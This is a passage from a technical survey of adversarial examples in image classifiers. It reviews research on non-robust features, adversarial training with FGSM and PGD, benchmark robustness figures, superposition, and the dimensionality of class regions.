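In later tests, this robustness faded quickly as the budget grew. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with max-norm attacks. At ε = 3/255, training on the rebuilt images gave a robust accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for the original images. At 8/255 it gave only 2.0%, while adversarial training gave 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported about 12% at 4/255 with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks.

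Crawford and colleagues also rebuilt a second set of images from the features of the network trained on the first set. The second set looked much more like the control images than like those from the robust network. The new network apparently relied on fragile patterns, even though its training images came from a robust network.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The second experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain information about the classes. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class t and used PGD to perturb the image until an ordinary network labelled it t. They then made t the image's label in a new training set. To a person, this set looks like normal photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unmodified images with their true labels.

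They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that moved each class to the next one in the list, so the target for every dog was "frog". Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
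| Relabelled, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The fixed-target result is lower than the random-target result but is stronger evidence. With random targets, the visible content of an image starts out unrelated to its new label, and the attack may add a faint trace of the target's visible, robust features, which a new network could learn from. Gabriel Goh showed that this "robust feature leakage" occurs and accounts for a small amount of the accuracy.

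With fixed targets, the visible content predicts the wrong answer, so a network that learned from it would call every normal dog a frog and score close to zero. A faint trace of frog could not outweigh the visible dog. The network trained on fixed targets instead gave normal CIFAR-10 images their true label 43.7% of the time and the next label in the list only 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the perturbations, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%, so the new network did learn from the visible content in that case.

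The fixed-target test also addresses a flaw that Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found in the definitions. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though the attack reverses only the useless part. But a network that learned such a mixture from the fixed-target images would associate the useful part with the wrong class and fail on normal images.

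Other groups have obtained similar results. On CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues measured 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, used random targets on five sets of medical images. Their networks reached 59.24% on tissue images, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. Because the targets were random, leakage may explain part of these scores.

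### The 2019 exchange over bugs and features

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, along with the authors' replies. Eric Wallace interpreted the relabelling result as distillation, in which a new network is trained on an old one's outputs and picks up what the old one learned. He showed that networks can also learn from other kinds of wrongly labelled data. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that the result holds when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network cannot simply be copying the old one's weights. They argued that if it is copying features instead, those features must be good predictors, or the new network would do badly on normal images.

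Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised a more serious difficulty by building adversarial examples that contain no such features. His attack searches for a perturbation that makes one network output the target class while ten others, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, still output the true class. Under a max-norm budget of 8/255, it fooled the original network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD examples.

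Nakkiran then ran the fixed-target experiment on these examples. The new network scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learned from the visible content. A network trained on ordinary PGD examples scored 23.7% and 40.4%, so it had also learned more from the visible content. In the original experiment, the network had learned more from the fragile features. Which kind of feature a network relies on more therefore depends on the set-up, including the type and size of the attack.

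Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile when the data contain no fragile pattern to learn. In his example, every image is all black or all white, with slight random noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can tell the two kinds apart even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then flipped the network's classification of almost every test image.

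This effect requires both label noise and pixel noise. To fit a wrongly labelled black square, the network has to distinguish it from the correctly labelled ones, and only the pixel noise sets it apart. The network's output therefore has to change steeply over tiny distances. After a single pass through the training data, before it had fitted the wrong labels, the network was still robust.

Real datasets also contain wrong labels. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade, 2020) found some in MNIST and CIFAR and identified them as one cause of vulnerability, but removing them was not enough to make networks robust.

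Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do or that the dataset alone is responsible. They concluded that fixing the bugs in a model will therefore not make it robust. Their claim is compatible with Nakkiran's results but weaker than the paper's title suggests.

### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many adversarial examples of each kind an ordinary attack produces. They trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting weights. They counted a perturbation as a bug, peculiar to the network under attack, if it barely changed the copies' average output. If it changed that output about as much as swapping in a real image of the target class would, they concluded that it had altered a feature of the data.

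Bugs were common when the perturbations were small. At ε = 3/255, about 40% of the successful examples changed the copies' output by less than a tenth of that amount. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. The method assumes that networks trained in the same way learn the same features, so a real feature that only one copy had learned could be counted as a bug.

Bugs sit at sharp minima of the loss for the target class. Ordinary changes such as a small rotation or crop returned about 86% of Nakkiran-style examples to their true label, whereas examples that altered features were about as stable as normal images. The bugs therefore resemble the isolated pockets that Szegedy and colleagues proposed in 2013, while the feature-based examples fit better with the broad regions that Goodfellow and colleagues described.

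### Useful for what?

Li, Wang and colleagues questioned whether patterns that help only with classification should count as real features. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 from the features of a robust network and from those of an ordinary one, as in the first experiment. On each version they trained networks by ordinary classification and by three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with what the same method achieved on normal images. Across the four methods, accuracy fell to as low as 79% of normal on the robust version and 31% on the non-robust version.

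Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. The experiment limits how far these features can be treated as a property of the data alone, but it does not contradict the original definition, which requires only a correlation with the label. The test was also hard for non-robust features because most of the visible content of each non-robust image came from a randomly chosen picture. A network that learns without labels is likely to concentrate on that content, even though the content does not predict the label.

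Even in classification, fragile features help only under some conditions. In Mouton and colleagues' tests on tissue images, an ordinary network scored 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. When the researchers degraded the test images with blur, noise, compression and similar changes, the ordinary network fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained one to 45.78%.

In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that fragile patterns can also mislead a network on clean images. An ordinary network was wrong and a mildly robust one right on 4.3% to 5.0% of ImageNet's validation images, depending on the architecture. For one ordinary network, removing fine detail from the images corrected 31.8% of these errors. Any two networks make different mistakes, so some disagreement is expected, but the corrections suggest that fine detail caused part of it. The opposite case,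 with the ordinary network right and the robust one wrong, was about twice as common.

### Shared features and transfer

On the linear account, adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn similar weights. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the weights are similar because networks trained on the same kind of data pick up the same predictive patterns, so reversing a pattern fools all of them. To test this, they trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images. Nakkiran's examples fitted the same trend, since they neither transferred nor taught a new network the true classes.

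In tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained to classify, but poorly between networks with the same architecture and different training methods. Transfer therefore seems to depend more on what a network learns to do than on its architecture.

Shared fragile features cannot fully explain why attacks transfer between networks, because robust networks also share weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports almost no similarity between the sensitive regions of different ordinary classifiers, but consistent similarity between those of adversarially trained ones. Attacks also transfer better between the adversarially trained classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also finds that attacks made on adversarially trained networks transfer well, and attributes this to features that people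 would also recognise, such as an object's shape. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) instead proposes that transfer depends on how similarly two networks arrange their features internally.

### A mismatch between two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out a simple case mathematically. Inputs with label y = ±1 follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ. The most accurate classifier is

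sign(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ).

If the coordinates vary independently, coordinate i gets the weight μᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ is its standard deviation. Suppose the first coordinate has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The second alone gives the right label 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the first, and it gets a weight of 40, compared with 1. But an attacker can move it from one class's average to the other's with a change of only 0.2, while the first would need a change of 2.

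The classifier in effect measures distance in standard deviations, whereas the L2 budget uses the same scale in every direction. This mismatch causes the vulnerability in this model. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, an attack adds the least loss when the data vary equally in all directions.

They also prove that adversarial training learns the correct means but overestimates the variances. For small budgets, a true variance s becomes

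s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ is smaller for larger budgets. If 1/λ is 0.1, the two weights in the example become 0.84 and 0.85. The classifier no longer relies mainly on the fragile coordinate, but its accuracy on clean data falls from 98.7% to about 86%. Such a cost is not inevitable, and Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

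This is a case of boundary tilting, but it happens because the direction in which the data hardly vary contains real information about the class, not because of the overfitting that Tanay and Griffin supposed. Such information also explains their own rescaled SVMs, which were both more accurate and more fragile, better than overfitting does.

### Conflict and overlap with the linearity hypothesis

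The two explanations conflict over whether a network's design is enough to make it vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed components that engineers had chosen for their linearity. But in the experiment with rebuilt images, changing only the images made the same architecture more robust under ordinary training. Engstrom and colleagues regard this as a counterexample to any claim that a particular component or training method causes vulnerability regardless of the dataset.

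The robustness in this counterexample was modest, and the rebuilt images came from an adversarially trained network, so adversarial training contributed to the result indirectly. The counterexample also does not refute the dot-product argument, because the new network may be just as linear as the old one but give less weight to fragile patterns.

Goh's analysis of linear models shows how the explanations can both be right. A linear feature has the form f(x) = a·x/s, where a is a list of weights and s is the standard deviation of a·x. Under a max-norm budget, its correlation with the label after the worst attack is

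E[y·f(x)] − ε‖a‖₁/s.

The first term measures how well the feature predicts the label and cannot exceed 1. The second is the shift from the dot-product argument, divided by the typical size of the score. For the colour image with 150,528 independent inputs, that ratio was about 11, so a linear feature with equal-sized weights would be non-robust however well it predicted the label. Training gives such a feature weight because it is useful, and the dot-product argument explains why a small perturbation can reverse it.

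Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that training can also create a fragile feature out of robust ones. In their model, the data form k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another and have length √d, where d is the number of inputs. A two-layer ReLU network could give each cluster its own hidden unit, and an attacker would then need a perturbation proportional to √d in length. But gradient descent from small starting weights makes each unit respond to an average of the cluster centres.

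To see why this is fragile, suppose that a unit's weight vector is the sum of the k/2 centres in one class. An input at one of these centres gets a score of d. The attacker subtracts a fraction 2/k of every centre in the class, and each subtraction lowers the score by 2d/k. As in the dot-product argument, these small changes add up, and together they reduce the score to zero. Because the centres are at right angles, the whole perturbation is only √(2d/k) long. With 100 clusters, that is about a seventh of the length of a centre.

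*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) supports a similar link in real networks. It reports that a classifier trained with only non-robust features available scored well above chance on images in which only robust features were useful. If fragile features are often combinations of robust ones, a network might become more robust by learning the parts separately. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that this works in their model, where a network trained to name the cluster instead of just the class withstands perturbations of length proportional to √d without adversarial training. More detailed labels also improved robustness in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

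## Robust training, superposition and the size of class regions

The most robust image classifiers today come from a stronger form of the adversarial training that Goodfellow and colleagues tried in 2014. Its objective is

min over θ of E[max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y)],

where E is again an average, here over the training data, and δ may be any perturbation within the budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem, which is to choose weights that keep even the worst loss low. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training algorithm runs an attack at every step and uses the result as an estimate.

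### Why one step was not enough

FGSM finds the exact maximum if the loss is linear across the whole budget. Ordinary networks are close enough to linear for the attack to work well, but training on FGSM examples can change that. Such training lowers the loss only at the original image and at the point where the single step lands. The network may become flatter everywhere within the budget, which makes it robust. But its loss may instead become curved, so that it rises partway along the step and falls again by the end. Suppose that at a distance t along the step, the loss exceeds its starting value by

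4h(t/ε)(1 − t/ε).

The excess is zero at t = ε, so FGSM appears to do no damage. At t = ε/2 the excess is h, which may be enough to change the label. PGD with steps of ε/4 reaches that point in two steps.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) observed this failure in *Fast Is Better Than Free* and called it catastrophic overfitting. During FGSM training, a network's accuracy against PGD could suddenly fall to zero while its accuracy against FGSM stayed high. They also found that FGSM training could produce networks nearly as robust as PGD training did, with far less computation, if the single step started from a random point within the budget and training stopped before any collapse.

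PGD training was already the standard method by then. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues had introduced it in 2017, along with the min-max objective. As Durgule recounts in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), they ran PGD from many random starting points and reached similarly high losses each time. They concluded that PGD reliably approximates the worst case for attacks that rely on gradients.

FGSM training made networks more nonlinear, which protected them against FGSM but left them open to another attack. This counts against the proposal that more nonlinear networks would be more robust. PGD computes gradients at many points within the perturbation budget, so added nonlinearity can't easily defeat it. This is consistent with the finding that PGD-trained networks are closer to linear than ordinary ones.

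If the loss is nearly linear within a max-norm budget, the inner maximum is approximately

J(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)‖₁.

Adversarial training then acts as a penalty on the L1 norm of the input gradient, much as it penalises ‖w‖₁ in logistic regression. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a related result for two-layer ReLU networks. As the network and the training set grow and the allowed perturbation shrinks towards zero at suitable rates, training approaches a classifier that, among the most accurate possible, minimises the average L1 norm of the input gradient plus a penalty for complexity. The theorem covers an objective that matches adversarial training exactly only for certain loss functions, but adversarial training also consistently reduced this norm in their experiments.

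### How robust the best networks are

Researchers usually compare robust networks on the leaderboard that *RobustBench* (2020) introduced, which scores them with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained networks on that leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust network for each dataset and budget.

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary network |
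|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, max norm, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, max norm, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

An attacker can therefore still fool the best CIFAR-10 network on about 18 of every 100 images under the max norm, besides the roughly 6 it gets wrong without an attack. These robust accuracies are upper bounds, because a stronger attack might succeed where AutoAttack fails. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

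The gap in clean accuracy between adversarially trained networks and the best ordinary ones overstates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because their architectures also differ. When Bunzel compared networks with the same architecture, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the max norm and 8.5 on ImageNet. A good explanation of adversarial examples should account for both this drop and the vulnerability that remains.

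### Features that share dimensions

One candidate is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Here a feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of fur, that the network represents as a direction in a hidden layer's activation space. Ilyas and colleagues instead use "feature" to mean any function of the input.

Suppose that a layer has d dimensions and that feature i has the direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i, the layer's activations are the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. To read off feature j, a later layer takes the dot product with vⱼ:

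vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ),

where h is the vector of activations and the sum covers every feature except j. With at most d features, all the directions can be at right angles, and the sum is zero. With more than d features they cannot, and the other features interfere with the reading. This does little harm on ordinary inputs if only a few features are active at a time, and a network can learn to ignore small readings.

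An attacker can make the interference large. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the overlaps vᵢ·vⱼ must have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.20. Take 0.2 as the size of every overlap, and suppose that the attacker changes each of the 99 other features by 0.05, choosing the sign that raises the reading of feature j. The reading rises by

99 × 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.99,

although feature j itself has not changed. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move it by only about 0.1. This is the same kind of sum as in the dot-product argument, with overlaps in place of weights and features in place of pixels. The linear explanation leaves open why a network would respond to so many irrelevant changes, and superposition offers a reason: the network has had to store unrelated features in overlapping directions.

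### Changing the amount of superposition

Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. They built on *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage and colleagues had already suggested a link with adversarial examples. Researchers can control superposition in these networks through the training data. The network stores more features than it has units if most features are zero in most inputs, because interference is then rare, but not if every feature is always present.

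Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data ranging from dense to sparse, then attacked each one with a single gradient step whose L2 length was 10% of the average input's. Networks with more superposition were generally more fragile, but vulnerability dipped sharply where features formed antipodal pairs, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. They do not explain the dip, but they suggest that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the amount.

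They then trained the same kind of network on an equal mix of clean and adversarial inputs. At a given level of sparsity, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. If robustness requires a network to store fewer features, that could also explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

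Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could neither set the amount of superposition nor measure it directly. They could only test whether robust training reduces it, using ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with L2 perturbation budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. As a proxy for superposition, they used the error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features. The error was lower for the more robust networks, as would be expected if they had less superposition.

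The lower error has at least one other possible explanation, though Gorton and Lewis could think of none. A robust network ignores much of the fine detail in an image, so its activations may vary in fewer directions. The activations would then be easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped as much as before.

They also counted the autoencoder features that each image activated. In the last stage of the network, PGD examples activated 351 on average, compared with 126 for clean images. This fits the idea that attacks work by activating many interfering features, but FGSM examples activated only 128. Either single-step attacks like FGSM exploit interference much less, or the high PGD count reflects how far PGD pushes activations from those of normal images.

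### Predicting the attack

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted the perturbations themselves. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. They can therefore recompute the correct label after any perturbation, and they count an attack as successful only if the network's answer changes and the correct label does not.

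Their network is linear. A matrix W compresses the input into a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, and each class c then gets a score from a direction w_c in that layer. Under an L2 budget, the perturbation that most favours class k over class j is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_k − w_j).

If the class directions overlap, this perturbation also changes the evidence for classes other than j and k. PGD found nearly the same perturbations as predicted. The cosine similarity between the found and predicted perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, the similarity was 0.

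This agreement is not very surprising, because the formula is the gradient of a score difference in a linear network and PGD follows gradients. A wider network provides a more informative comparison. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles to one another, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed at every budget tested. Both networks are linear, so linearity alone cannot explain why only the compressed one was vulnerable.

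Superposition may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes appeared together, and trained networks from different random starting weights. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When certain pairs of classes occurred together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement and 98% transferred. One network's arrangement may be a rotated version of another's, but rotation leaves every dot product unchanged, so the best attack is the same for both. These results are compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' view that attacks transfer because networks learn from similar data, and they add a mechanism inside the network.

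The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car, for example, would affect the scores of the other classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had 10. The 2-dimensional networks, where the prediction worked best, were also the least like networks in normal use, with 58.7% accuracy on clean images compared with 89.3% for the 10-dimensional ones.

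Strong weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer. As it reduced the effective dimensionality of the activations from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. However, these correlations describe an attack's side effects on other classes, not how large a perturbation the attack needs.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Logistic regression supports the claim that it is not necessary, because it has no hidden layer in which features could overlap, yet FGSM easily makes it misclassify inputs.

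### The size of class regions

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all images to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They argue that if this set extends through nearly all of image space, every image will lie close to it, including images of other classes.

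To sample the set, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class, keeping every pixel within its legal range, until the probability passes 0.9. They then measure the dimension of many such samples with the participation ratio,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary in a single direction and equals the number of input dimensions if they vary equally in all of them.

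A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input numbers. The perceptual manifolds of an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy had a participation ratio of about 3,060. Real photographs of a single class had a ratio of about 10, and a second method gave a dimension of about 20 for them. On ImageNet, the dimension was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, produced equally large regions for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli describe the mismatch between networks and people as exponential.

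They illustrate the link to adversarial examples with a simple model in which the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random pixel values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in mean square, and in these directions nothing can reduce the difference. The second term is the distance left over in the other directions if the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. In simulations with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

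A squared L2 distance of 50 is still far too large for an adversarial example, since a max-norm budget of 8/255 allows at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The model also depends on the radii as much as on the dimension, so a high-dimensional region is close only if it is also wide. If d equals D but R is close to zero, the formula gives 512, the same as for a single point.

Measurements on real networks are stronger evidence. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracies. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions, with a participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust. Their regions also lay further from random noise, at a squared distance of up to about 600, compared with close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions. Distances from natural images followed the same pattern but were slightly shorter. ImageNet networks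 showed the same trends.

In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the regions for deer, dog and horse had participation ratios between 80 and 140, and samples from them looked recognisably like those animals. Most samples from higher-dimensional regions looked like noise. But a network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, so a network can become considerably more robust while some of its class regions remain almost as high-dimensional as before.

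### What the dimension measures

These results are correlational. Nobody has yet reduced the dimension of a network's class regions directly and checked whether the network became more robust. Adversarial training could cause both the lower dimension and the greater robustness by making the input gradient smaller, since an image then has to change more before the network becomes confident in a new class.

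The sampling method also makes the measured dimension depend on how far the images have to move. Random noise varies about equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is close to 3,072 before gradient ascent begins. If a tiny change is enough to reach a probability of 0.9, the samples are still almost pure noise and the ratio stays high. If the images have to move a long way, the gradient can give them a common pattern, which lowers the ratio. A ratio of 3,060 may therefore mainly show that the class region passes close to nearly every noise image.

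In the strict mathematical sense, every non-empty perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions, whether the network is robust or fragile. A network's probabilities change continuously, so if an image scores above 0.9, so do all sufficiently similar images. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread out, which can differ between robust and fragile networks.

Ordinary networks often assign a probability of at least 95% to their answers on CIFAR-10 test images, but robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% to correct answers. With a threshold of 0.9, a robust network's perceptual manifold therefore excludes many images that the network classifies correctly. This lower confidence could explain part of the apparent shrinkage. Matching the threshold to each network's usual confidence would test this.

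Researchers already knew that networks confidently classify noise. In an appendix to their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 images of random noise to classifiers trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever a classifier assigned any class a probability above 0.5. A maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A linear softmax classifier made it on 59.8%, and an RBF network on none.

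They attributed the result to linearity. A linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data, so the region where a linear classifier is confident extends without limit in most directions. On this account, nearly linear behaviour produces large class regions, so the two explanations of adversarial examples are compatible.

On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network labelled about half of the noise images it misclassified as "frog" and none as "airplane". But one gradient-sign step towards a chosen class often produced that label. The success rate averaged 75.3% over the ten classes, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network until it made no errors on random noise, but a single FGSM step from a noise image could still fool it.
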